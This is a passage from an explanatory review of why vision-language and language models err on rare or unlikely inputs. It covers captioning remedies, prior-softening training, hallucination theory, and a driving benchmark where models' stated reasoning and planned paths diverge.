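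With firmer labels and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1 reached 60.8%. That score is hard to interpret because every altered animal had exactly one extra leg, so a model given the hint could answer "five" for a dog without counting. The same hint reduced the share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number of legs to 13%, but the model still couldn't count them reliably and was right only 8% of the time.

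How much an answer-time method could achieve depends on how much information about the image the network has encoded. Vo and colleagues tested this on a small version of LLaVA-OneVision by training a simple classifier on the output of its vision encoder to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The classifier was right 95% of the time. The full model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. A classifier trained on the language model's last layer still scored 89%.

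The classifiers may have detected traces of the editing that added the fifth leg, rather than the leg itself. If they did detect the leg, the information was still present near the end of the network, and a better way of reading it out could correct many answers without retraining.

One practical drawback of demonstrations is that someone has to know what kind of question is coming and supply suitable examples. A captioner for blind users mostly receives ordinary photographs, and giving it as many odd examples as Wang, Wu and colleagues used could make it report oddities that aren't there. Their demonstrations also came with direct questions, but a caption generator receives none, so it would have to mention the third leg without being asked about it.

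## Remedies that change the training

Training can build a correction into a model's weights, so nobody has to choose suitable examples for each new picture. But it may also change the captions of ordinary pictures, which the model already described well. The earliest work of this kind dealt with a simpler fault, in which captioners could not name objects absent from their training captions.

### Teaching captioners new objects

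In *Captioning Images with Diverse Objects*, Venugopalan, Mooney and colleagues (2016) trained one network on three tasks at once: naming the objects in labelled images, predicting the next word of plain text, and captioning pictures. They simply added the three penalties together:

total penalty = caption penalty + image penalty + text penalty

Because the tasks shared weights, the network could learn what an otter looks like from labelled images and how the word "otter" is used from text. It could then write captions about otters without having been trained on any that mentioned one.

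To test this, the researchers removed eight kinds of object, including buses, pizzas and zebras, from the captioned pictures in MSCOCO but kept them in the image task. An ordinary captioner never named any of the eight, so its F1 score was 0, while the new one scored 48.8. Much of the improvement came from preventing the network from forgetting. When only the captioning task adjusted the image recogniser, the score was 25.4, because the recogniser lost the ability to recognise objects that the captions didn't mention. Freezing the recogniser raised the score to 39.7, and continuing to train on all three tasks together raised it to 48.8.

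The method also helped with rare words. For 52 objects that MSCOCO captions seldom mention, such as bonsai trees and teapots, the share of pictures whose caption included the right word rose from 2.9% to 35.2%. But the network still sometimes named familiar objects instead, and described a man holding a sitar as holding a baseball bat.

The test with eight objects was small, and the objects had been chosen so that each had a similar one left in the training data. Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *nocaps*, therefore built a larger test, with 15,100 pictures and nearly 400 kinds of object that MSCOCO captions rarely or never mention. Captioners could learn the new objects from a separate collection of labelled images. The best system used an object detector and forced each caption to include words for some of the detected objects. On pictures containing only new kinds of object, this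 raised the CIDEr score from 30.1 to 66.7, while captions written by people scored 91.6.

The test mainly measures whether a captioner can name new things, though a few of the pictures show odd combinations, such as an army tank at a petrol station. Forcing the right name into a caption doesn't remove the model's expectations about the surrounding words. For a man in a red hat holding a shotgun, the system wrote "A man in a red hat holding a baseball rifle". It wrote the same caption when the researchers gave it the correct object labels, so better detection wouldn't have fixed the error.

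The gains on new objects also came with a loss on familiar ones. The CIDEr score on ordinary MSCOCO pictures fell from 116.2 to 95.4. Later systems did much better on *nocaps*. The paper on one of them, VIVO, claimed in its title to surpass human performance, but *NOC-REK* (2022) gives examples where a captioner using VIVO still left out the new object.

### Penalising a guess from context

A captioner that has learned the words "man" and "woman" can still choose between them based on the snowboard in the picture. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, changed the training penalty to discourage this. They started from the *Show and Tell* captioner and a set of MSCOCO pictures with about three men for every woman. Some of the human captions were guesses, since annotators wrote "man" for snowboarders whose clothing hid their gender.

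The new training used two versions of each picture, the original and a copy in which a patch of average colour covered the person. It added two penalties to the usual one:

confusion penalty = |P("woman" | covered picture) − P("man" | covered picture)|

confidence penalty = P("man" | original picture) / P("woman" | original picture)

The second formula is for pictures that annotators described as showing a woman, and the fraction is inverted for men. Suppose a picture shows a snowboard and a covered person, and the model gives "man" a probability of 0.6 and "woman" 0.1. The confusion penalty is 0.5, and the model can reduce it only by bringing the two probabilities closer together. When the person is visible, the confidence penalty falls as the right word becomes more likely relative to the wrong one. A model that gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.4, and it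 can keep a fairly high probability for "person" without being penalised for it.

The share of captions with the wrong gender fell from 12.8% to 7.0% on one test set, and from 19.3% to 8.1% on another with equal numbers of men and women.

| | Right word | Wrong word | No gendered word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, ordinary training | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| Women, new penalties | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% |
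| Men, ordinary training | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Men, new penalties | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

For women, about half of the eliminated errors became correct words and the other half became neutral words such as "person". For men, the captions only became vaguer. This may still be an improvement, since a wrong word is worse than a neutral one, but the error rate fell partly because the captions were less specific. Overall caption quality fell slightly, from 25.2 to 24.3 on METEOR, a standard measure.

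The confusion penalty also pushes the model away from correct probabilities. With three men for every woman, "man" is the better guess when the person is covered, just as "sea" was the better guess for the blurred walruses. Burns and colleagues ruled out that guess because they considered it unfair to base gender on the surroundings. For walruses, the same penalty would make the model worse at describing blurred pictures.

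Showing the model women as often as men left the error rate at 12.9%. The researchers suggest that this failed because the objects around the people were still unbalanced, and they note that balancing every combination isn't feasible. Their own method doesn't need balanced data, but someone must specify the competing words and mark the evidence in each training picture. That is practical for "man" and "woman", but much less so for every association a model learns about animals, furniture and fruit.

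### Changing the pictures

Covering part of a picture can also create new training examples. *Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that hid important objects in pictures, or important words in questions, and added the results to the training data. It reports that the method led to a large improvement on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Developers could also train on counterfactual images with matching captions, such as a picture of a five-legged dog captioned "a dog with five legs".

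Training on such pairs could fail in two ways that a test on similar pictures wouldn't reveal. A model might learn that dogs often have five legs, which would change its prior without making it rely more on the picture. It would then misdescribe ordinary dogs, and testing on normal pictures would expose this. The model might also learn to recognise traces of image editing, which would show up in a test on normal pictures edited in ways that leave the scene ordinary.

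Fang and colleagues' caption test suggests that training examples should also cover what is false. When the four models tested kept a wrong word they had chosen from the text alone, such as "volleyball" for the women playing soccer, they still recognised that someone was playing soccer 64 to 93% of the time. But they rejected false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, only 16 to 30% of the time. That figure was 53 to 61% when they had used the picture to correct the word. A general tendency to answer "yes" would explain some of the low scores. Still, captions that describe only what is in the picture give a model little training in rejecting things that are likely but absent.

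### Changing the captions

A cheaper approach is to keep the pictures and rewrite their captions. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested this with a large set of machine-written captions. Training on the full set improved recognition in 18 of 20 categories, such as animals, plants and landmarks, by 9% on average. The average advantage over other caption sets was 3.8% when each set supplied 20 million examples, so much of the gain probably came from having more data. The test measured how well models named things, not how well they described unlikely scenes.

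*MINER* (Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues, 2026) used a VLM to rewrite captions so that each named one easily overlooked object. The objects came from crowded photographs, and each was the only one of its kind in the picture and covered at most 5% of it. Half covered less than about 0.65%. "Rare" meant rare within the picture, so an ordinary object such as a baseball glove could count. The paper used the captions only to test image search, so it shows that a model can produce such captions but not that training on them helps.

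In *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on module to help a VLM with objects that are rare in the training data, leaving the VLM's own weights unchanged. The module learns a representation of each rare object from pictures and synonyms, then uses it to adjust the image vectors and add hints to the prompt. It improved recognition and reasoning on two benchmarks. Like the 2016 captioner, it addresses unfamiliar objects, whereas a picture of a walrus in a jungle shows a familiar animal in an unlikely place.

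### Asking people for what they leave out

Rewriting captions won't supply missing details if the person or model rewriting them leaves out what caption writers usually leave out. To test whether better instructions would help, Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 MSCOCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Three were adapted from existing collections, and the fourth asked explicitly for position, number, negation and time. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind of information.

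| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (used for Molmo) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Kamath and colleagues | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People mostly supplied what the instructions asked for. Under the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions, which mention counts and positions, they included more of both but still almost never mentioned time. Asking for longer captions didn't solve the problem either. In 50 captions of at least 50 words, written under the MSCOCO instructions, position and number appeared about twice as often as before, but negation and time didn't appear at all.

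Even people given good instructions may leave out the details needed to describe odd pictures. Someone asked to count objects will write "two dogs" without adding that each has four legs. Most of the counts in the study were "two", partly because few of the photographs showed more than two of anything.

The team lacked the resources to collect enough captions to train a model, so they ran a substitute experiment. Their instructions had produced counts in 39% of captions, so they assembled about 26,000 existing examples in which 39% involved counting, including 9,000 from TallyQA, a set of counting questions. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on this mixture and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the same amount of LLaVA's usual data.

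| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Share of counting data | Counting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.0% | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the usual data | 6.9% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the counting mixture | 39.0% | 54.4% |

The advantage over the usual data was 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 test pictures. The model never trained on captions written under the new instructions, and the TallyQA examples were probably better for teaching counting, because the team chose the same number of examples for each count from two to ten. So the experiment shows that more counting data helps a little with counting, but it doesn't test negation, where the instructions made the largest difference and models were weakest.

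### Penalising the prior directly

An alternative to adding what the data lack is to train a model to stop answering from its expectations, or prior. *Seeing is Believing* compares two such methods on Qwen3-VL-8B. Post-hoc estimates how probable each answer would be with an empty image and penalises those that the prior favours. NaPO, a form of preference training, teaches the model to favour an answer that fits the picture over one that fits the prior. The paper also introduces MAPS (Model-Aware Prior Softening), which trains the model on text.

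The first two columns below come from ViSiP-Bench. The others come from general tests. MMMU-Pro covers reasoning about images in many academic subjects, and RealWorldQA uses ordinary photographs.

| Method | Prior adherence | Filtered accuracy | MMMU-Pro | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.67% | 51.29% | 55.90 | 71.50 |
| Post-hoc | 32.05% | 61.94% | 41.88 | 53.08 |
| NaPO | 37.09% | 57.34% | 49.51 | 66.00 |
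| MAPS | 35.09% | 59.01% | 56.84 | 71.68 |

Post-hoc reduced prior adherence the most, by 10.6 points, but it also lowered scores by 14 points on MMMU-Pro and 18 on RealWorldQA. For a captioner that mostly receives ordinary photographs, those losses far outweigh the gain. NaPO reduced prior adherence less, but it also lowered the benchmark scores less.

The model's answers without a picture help to explain the damage. Before training, it gave the odd answer on 147 of the 4,500 items. After Post-hoc training it did so on 385, and with MAPS on 154. Random guessing would produce about 1,125, so the model still had expectations after Post-hoc training, but the penalty had weakened useful ones along with harmful ones.

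### How MAPS works

MAPS tries to change only the expectations that a particular model holds most strongly. It starts from a list of 1,200 common-sense expectations, such as "water flows downward", which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote. The method has five steps:

1. Claude writes a question about each expectation, with ten possible answers.
2. The model answers without a picture, and the researchers record its probability for each option.
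3. They keep the expectations for which one option has a probability above 90%.
4. For each of these, Claude writes 20 single sentences about exceptions that are rare but real, such as water that appears to flow upward in a magic show.
5. The model trains on the sentences, with no pictures, using LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights.

MAPS achieved about 70% of Post-hoc's reduction in prior adherence with almost no loss on the general tests. The largest drop was 1.6 points, on MMStar. MAPS also reduced adherence more than contrastive decoding did, though by only 4 points. In six other models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the same training reduced adherence by 3.4 to 8.1 points and changed no general score by more than 0.9.

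The 90% threshold matters a good deal. The researchers tried others while keeping the total amount of training text the same.

| Threshold | Prior adherence | MMMU-Pro | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.09% | 50.90 | 63.84 |
| 80% | 34.24% | 54.17 | 66.81 |
| 90% | 35.09% | 56.84 | 69.27 |
| 95% | 38.41% | 56.10 | 71.02 |
| No training | 42.67% | 55.90 | 70.90 |

The figures in *Seeing is Believing* support its claim that a low threshold gives worse results on the general tests, but not its claim that the same is true on ViSiP-Bench, where adherence was lowest at 50%. Choosing only the strongest expectations protected the model's general abilities but didn't reduce adherence further. Training on true sentences can itself do harm, since the 50% version lost 5 points on MMMU-Pro.

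### Why text might change how a model reads a picture

Training on sentences alone could help a model recognise a square watermelon, because the language model that writes the answer uses the same weights to process words and image vectors. In the walrus calculation, the prior favoured "sea" by 1,000 to 1, and a clear picture given half its proper weight favoured "jungle" by only 100 to 1. Suppose that training on sentences about walruses in strange places reduced the prior to 50 to 1. With the same picture at the same half weight, the odds would then favour "jungle" by 2 to 1. Without a picture, the model would still answer "sea" 98% of the time. That fits the finding that MAPS hardly changed the number of odd answers given without an image.

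A softer prior can't be the whole explanation. In this calculation, the picture contributes 100 to 1 both before and after the training, so the Visual Information Gain, which measures that contribution, should stay the same. But with MAPS, it rose from 10.6 to 18.8 on average. The training may have increased the picture's influence, or it may have made the model more confident in whatever it answers, which would also raise the measure. Post-hoc training raised it to 19.8 while making the model much worse on ordinary photographs, so a high value isn't good evidence of better vision.

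Separate experiments confirm that knowledge can pass from text to pictures, with some loss. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people and generated portraits and written descriptions of each. They trained one copy of Gemma 3 4B to name the people from descriptions and another to name them from portraits. Each copy could then name people from the other kind of input, but less accurately, and transfer was weaker from text to pictures than from pictures to text.

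Varied descriptions raised accuracy on text almost to 100% without closing the gap, and versions of the model with 12 and 27 billion parameters transferred knowledge at about the same rate. Adding generated portraits paired with descriptions helped, even though the portraits showed other invented people, while ordinary MSCOCO pairs made no improvement. Naming a person is a different task from overriding an expectation, but the result suggests that MAPS might work better if some of its sentences came with pictures of rare scenes.

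### Does MAPS work beyond its own list?

The training text for MAPS and the pictures in ViSiP-Bench both come from the same 1,200 expectations. *Seeing is Believing* says that the researchers kept the two apart "at the prompt level", but the same exceptions could still appear in both. If the list includes the expectation that swans are white, 20 sentences about exceptions to it will very probably mention a black swan, and the test may well show one. A model trained on sentences about black swans could do better on that picture without paying more attention to pictures in general.

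The model isn't simply repeating exceptions it has memorised, because it would then give many more odd answers without the picture. But the benefit may depend on which expectations the text covers. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% left fewer expectations in the training text, with more sentences about each, and the reduction in adherence shrank by more than 40%. If MAPS mainly taught a general habit of trusting the picture, the total amount of text might matter more than the coverage. This evidence is weak, though, because more varied text could also be better at teaching a general habit.

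The tests on six other models show that the method works on different networks, but not whether it works on expectations that weren't in the training data. The general benchmarks don't test this either, since they aren't collections of odd pictures. *Seeing is Believing* doesn't report either of two better tests: training on half of the 1,200 expectations and measuring adherence on the other half, or running the trained models on a benchmark from a separate source, such as CounterCount.

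## The argument that models trained on frequencies cannot handle rare situations

MAPS softens a model's expectations by working through a list, and no list can include every exception. A more general argument holds that learning from frequencies is itself the problem. It has four steps:

1. Training lowers a model's average error over its data.
2. A rare situation adds very little to that average.
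3. A model can therefore stay wrong about the rare situation at almost no cost.
4. There are always more kinds of rare situation, so more data can never finish the job.

These steps support the conclusion that such a model will always get some rare situations wrong. The stronger claim that it will get rare situations wrong in general requires a further premise, that rare situations have too little in common with frequent ones for the model to learn from the resemblance.

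### How a good average can hide bad errors

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, write a model's average error as

R = Σ p(z) × r(z)

Here z is a kind of situation, p(z) is how often it occurs, r(z) is the model's average error on it, and Σ means the sum over all kinds. The numbers below are invented.

| Pictures | Share of all pictures | Error rate | Added to the average |
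|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in their usual surroundings | 99% | 1% | 0.99 points |
| Animals in unlikely surroundings | 1% | 70% | 0.70 points |
| All | 100% | | 1.69 points |

This model is right about 98.3% of the pictures but wrong about most of the odd ones. Correcting every error on the odd pictures would raise its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. If only one picture in 10,000 were odd, getting all the odd ones wrong would lower its accuracy by 0.01 points.

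A model can have a low average error and still do badly on rare cases, because they carry little weight in the average. This doesn't mean the model will stay wrong about them, because they still carry some weight, and improving on unlikely pictures without getting worse on others always lowers the average error. Errors on rare cases persist when the model lacks the capacity to fix them, when training stops too early, or when there are too few examples to learn from.

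The training penalty also gives rare errors more weight than an error rate does. The penalty is 13.8 when a model gives the right word a probability of one in a million and 0.01 when the probability is 99%, so one such error counts as much as about 1,400 words predicted with high confidence.

Nor are rare situations always difficult. Xia and colleagues trained a model to plan a pedestrian's path, using about 500 hours of street-walking videos. They called a scene rare if it had an unusual combination of objects and movement, and hard if the model's path was among the furthest from the one the person took. Only 14% of the rare scenes were hard, and only 24% of the hard scenes were rare. Rare scenes were still about three times as likely to be hard as scenes in general. (The two percentages don't quite fit the paper's definition of rare as the top 5%, so that ratio is approximate.)

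Extra training on hard scenes reduced the average error on a fixed set of hard test scenes from 0.286 to 0.230 metres, but raised it on the whole test set from 0.094 to 0.121 metres. When the extra training also included random scenes, the error was 0.217 metres on the hard scenes and 0.093 metres on the whole set. The researchers had picked the hard test scenes by the original model's errors, so almost any retraining might have helped a little, but training on random scenes alone reduced the error on them only to 0.277 metres. The model could therefore improve on its worst cases with almost no loss of accuracy on the rest, once those cases had more weight in training.

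The claim that rare cases never run out is true of combinations, since nobody can photograph every animal in every setting. But a model that has learned the parts separately may not need an example of every combination, as the experiments on new pairs of objects showed.

### Sentences nobody has written

A sentence that has never occurred is the extreme case of a rare one. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". He assumed that neither had ever occurred in English and concluded that any statistical model would rule out both as equally "remote" from English, although only the first is grammatical.

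Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, identified the unstated assumption that a statistical model gives zero probability to anything it hasn't seen. This is true of a model whose probabilities are simply the frequencies in its data, but such a model fits its data too closely to work well on new text. The usual remedy is smoothing, which reserves some probability for unseen events. Turing and Good developed one such method, which was published in 1953, before Chomsky's book appeared.

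Pereira then tried a very simple model on Chomsky's pair. It predicts each word from the one before, by way of 16 classes that it works out for itself from newspaper text:

P(next word | word) = Σ P(class | word) × P(next word | class)

The sum runs over the classes. If "green" never comes before "ideas" in the newspapers, but "new" and "big" do, the model will still give "green ideas" a reasonable probability as long as the three adjectives share a class. The class model also has far fewer numbers to learn. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it needs about 320,000, while a table of all word pairs has 100 million entries.

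This model gave Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times the probability of its reversal. Sprouse and colleagues (2018) report that even a model based on three-word sequences makes the sentence about 38 times as probable as the reversal.

That refutes the claim as Chomsky wrote it. Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, argues that Chomsky's broader point still holds. A probability model needs a theory of induction, meaning some way to generalize from its data to cases the data doesn't include. Hao adds that every language model has one built in.

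How a model describes a new case therefore depends on which old cases it treats as similar, and we can't predict the description just from knowing that the model learned from frequencies. A model that groups walruses with seals can learn about walruses from captions about seals, but most of those captions are about seals in or near the sea, so the model may wrongly place a walrus there too.

### Facts that appear only once

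Similar cases don't help a model with a fact that nothing else predicts. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. No rule connects her with tuna, so a model that hasn't read about her lunch can't work out what she ate. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that predicts text of this kind well must make up such facts at a certain rate.

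The proof starts by using the share of facts that appear only once in a sample to estimate how many remain unseen. If 20% of the facts in a large random sample appear exactly once, then about 20% of the facts in further text will be new. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things really occur, must assign about that much probability to statements absent from its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods when the model generates text.

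For n training documents with at most one fact in each, the simplest version of the result is

false statements ≥ facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where the first two quantities are rates, and the inequality holds for at least 99% of possible training sets. Suppose that a million documents contain 200,000 facts that appear only once, and that there are ten million possible falsehoods for every true fact. The last two terms then come to about 0.7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would produce falsehoods at least 19.3% of the time.

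More data doesn't necessarily lower this rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of collection, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. This is the best theoretical support for the claim that collecting more data will never exhaust the rare cases.

However, the bound holds only if the facts are arbitrary and the unseen statements are equally likely, on average, to be true. The simplest version also assumes that no unseen fact is much more probable than the others. According to *Innovation* (2026), dropping the condition on probabilities makes the error term grow with the training set, until the bound no longer rules anything out.

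Calibration is the condition that developers can most easily change. Kalai and Vempala stress that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, since training after the first stage often reduces false statements while making the model less calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately miscalibrating a model, by concentrating probability on facts it has learned well, reduced hallucination.

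The result hardly applies to odd pictures. Kalai and Vempala exempt facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. They also see no clear statistical reason for errors that a model could catch by checking its output against a source document. A caption generator is in a similar position, because a clear picture shows whether the walruses are in a jungle. An arbitrary fact in captioning would be one that the picture doesn't show, such as a stranger's name.

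### Rare tasks with one right answer

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that how common an answer is would affect language models' accuracy even when the input fully determines the answer, because the models are first trained to predict the next word. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12, though both are equally easy to decode by following the rule.

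| GPT-4's task | What varied | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a word game | The version of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a shift cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

The individual errors closely resemble captions that describe the usual scene instead of the actual one. GPT-4 correctly decoded the message "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter was shifted by 13 places. When the shift was 12, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

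These results are better evidence for the argument than Kalai and Vempala's theorem, at least for captions. The models had everything they needed to find the right answer, but they still produced a likely sentence instead. But McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected errors, so the size of the gaps isn't typical of the tasks people usually give language models.

The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. On the original tasks, o1 did about as well on rare versions as on common ones. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. A gap reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

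The likelihood of the answer still made a large difference. In the cipher task, o1's accuracy rose from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain the lower accuracy. Training in reasoning seems to have removed most of the loss of accuracy on rare tasks, but less of the loss on unlikely answers. The loss on unlikely answers matters more for captioning, which is a very common task but requires an unlikely answer when the picture is odd. However, the study tested a 2024 version of o1, so its results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

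Two later studies used the same cipher. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell asked small models which shift had produced a string of random letters (*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, 2026). No shift is a better answer than any other, but the models clearly favored some, and the favored shifts differed from model to model. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts spelling out a procedure helped most with the less common shifts. Like the demonstrations that improved leg counts, these prompts did not change the models' weights, so the models were already capable of better answers than they usually gave.

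### Unlikely and impossible events

An odd scene also tests whether a model has learned what can happen, not just what usually happens. *Event knowledge in large language models* examined this by swapping the participants in a sentence. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so a model can't pick the plausible one by counting words.

Five language models gave the possible event a higher probability than the impossible one in 93 to 98% of such pairs. When the swapped event was merely unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they scored the likelier version higher only 74 to 84% of the time, compared with 95% for people. Larger models did better on these pairs, but a gap remained even at 30 billion parameters.

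In each of those pairs, the right choice was also the more typical event. The parking-ticket sentences from Michaelov and colleagues tested models on events that are possible but untypical, like those in odd pictures. No model did better than chance at preferring the odd but possible sentence to the impossible one. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones, and often worse. Much of the success with laptops and teachers may therefore have come from recognising typical events.

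Rarity alone doesn't stop a model from learning a distinction, though. Impossible events, such as chilling a drink with fire, and inconceivable ones, such as chilling it with yesterday, are both absent from the world. Hu and colleagues found that the probabilities from neural language models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters distinguished the two kinds, while those from a strong statistical model without a neural network did not. Both types of model learn from text statistics, so the difference must lie in how they generalise.

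Lepori and colleagues looked for knowledge that a model's word choices don't show. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in category, such as one improbable and one impossible, and subtracted the model's internal vector for one sentence from its vector for the other. They averaged these differences over many pairs to get a direction. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction.

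The method did better than sentence probabilities even on pairs designed to mislead, such as research "funded by" a traveler and research "funded by" a microscope. Those pairs come from the psychology experiment that Michaelov and colleagues used for their English sentences. So a model's internal activity often contains the distinction even for the kind of sentences on which its probabilities fail. However, Lepori and colleagues classify the microscope sentence as inconceivable, not merely impossible. In the one model whose training they followed, the ability to identify inconceivable events emerged early, while the ability to distinguish improbable events from ones that break a law of nature emerged last.

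### The octopus and the bear

Another objection is that text leaves some things out, no matter how much of it there is. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually it starts answering in place of one of the people.

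The octopus handles small talk well enough. Then the remaining islander writes that a bear is attacking and there are only some sticks nearby, and asks what to do. The octopus can't devise a defence because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to. Bender and Koller gave a similar message to GPT-2, an early language model, and its replies were unhelpful.

Present-day chatbots answer such a message sensibly, but this doesn't refute the argument. The bear is a poor test because the web is full of advice about bears, and the octopus had read none. The octopus had neither a link between words and things nor any information about bears, and its failure could come from either lack.

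Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill disputed the argument itself in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They hold that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that a model can learn those relations from text. An octopus that had never seen a bear or a stick might still think of a way to scare off a bear if it knew that bears are heavy, that they dislike noise and that sticks make noise when banged together.

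The argument applies less to caption generators, because they learn from pictures. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning if its training data connected words to something outside language. Captioned pictures provide that connection very often for "red" but hardly ever for "no wheels".

### A proof that no training text contained

Recent mathematics is much harder to reconcile with the idea that models can only reproduce what is common. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s.

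The determinant and the permanent are two ways of reducing a square table of numbers to a single number. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast methods for finding the determinant of a large table, but two proofs establish that there are none for the permanent, even though the two look equally difficult. The number of additions and multiplications the permanent requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

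Nobody had a proof before, so the models can't have recalled one from their training text. Many of the steps may have been familiar, but the combination was new, and a single wrong step could have invalidated the proof. A general inability to go beyond frequent text therefore can't be what prevents a model from describing a three-legged peacock.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train the models that write such proofs. In that training, p(z) in the formula for average error is no longer the frequency of a situation in human writing, because developers can set as many hard problems as they like, and r(z) can measure whether the answer is right instead of how closely it resembles what people wrote. The proofs therefore count directly against the claim that nothing can fix the fault, but they are weaker evidence that predicting text alone would have been enough.

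Mathematics also suits this kind of training unusually well because a proof checker can reject bad attempts, so a system can try many times and needs to succeed only once. A caption generator should be right the first time about every picture. No program can check a caption with the same certainty as a proof, and the question-based reward in CapRL++ is only a partial substitute for such a check.

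### Rare driving scenes

Driving models also have to interpret images of rare situations, but no proof checker can verify their decisions. In nuScenes, a standard collection of driving data, going straight and making ordinary turns account for about 90% of manoeuvres, so a good average score can hide poor performance in rare situations. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, therefore present KITScenes LongTail, a collection of a thousand unusual scenes gathered over two years, including accidents, road closures and construction zones.

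Ten models had to reason in words about a scene and then plan a path for the car. In 50 to 97% of the scenes, depending on the model, the steering, the acceleration or both differed between the reasoning and the planned path. For example, a model might write that it would slow down and steer left around a closed lane, then plan a path straight ahead at the same speed.

To find out which version was better, the researchers used a simple model of a car's motion to turn the stated actions into a path. They then scored that path and the original one from 0 (a crash) to 10 (driving like an expert). A safe path that ignored the driving instruction got about 4. These are six of the ten models.

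| Model | Path matched all stated actions | Stated actions won, ties excluded | Score of planned path | Score of stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 37.9% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5% | 67.9% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9% | 60.5% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 80.0% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7% | 85.1% | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7% | 79.8% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

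Carrying out the stated actions improved the average score for eight of the ten models. The exceptions were Alpamayo 2 and its predecessor, which already planned the best paths. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most of the models reason well enough about what to do but fail to turn that reasoning into a path.

Part of the improvement may come from smoother paths, which can score higher even if the decisions behind them are no better. The motion model always produces a physically sensible path, and the gains were largest for the models whose own paths were worst, such as Molmo2-ER, which often just copied the car's past path into the future. The collection also leaves out ordinary driving, so the comparison can't show that rarity caused the mismatch between words and actions.

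Wagner and colleagues also report that models that reason handle these scenes better than models that don't. That was true of three of the four driving models with reasoning, but AutoVLA scored 3.13, below two of the three models without reasoning. Removing the reasoning from those four models changed their scores by less than 0.2 points, and nonsensical reasoning had only a moderate effect on the Alpamayo models' paths. The written reasoning therefore can't explain much of the reasoning models' advantage, which may come from differences in training or size.

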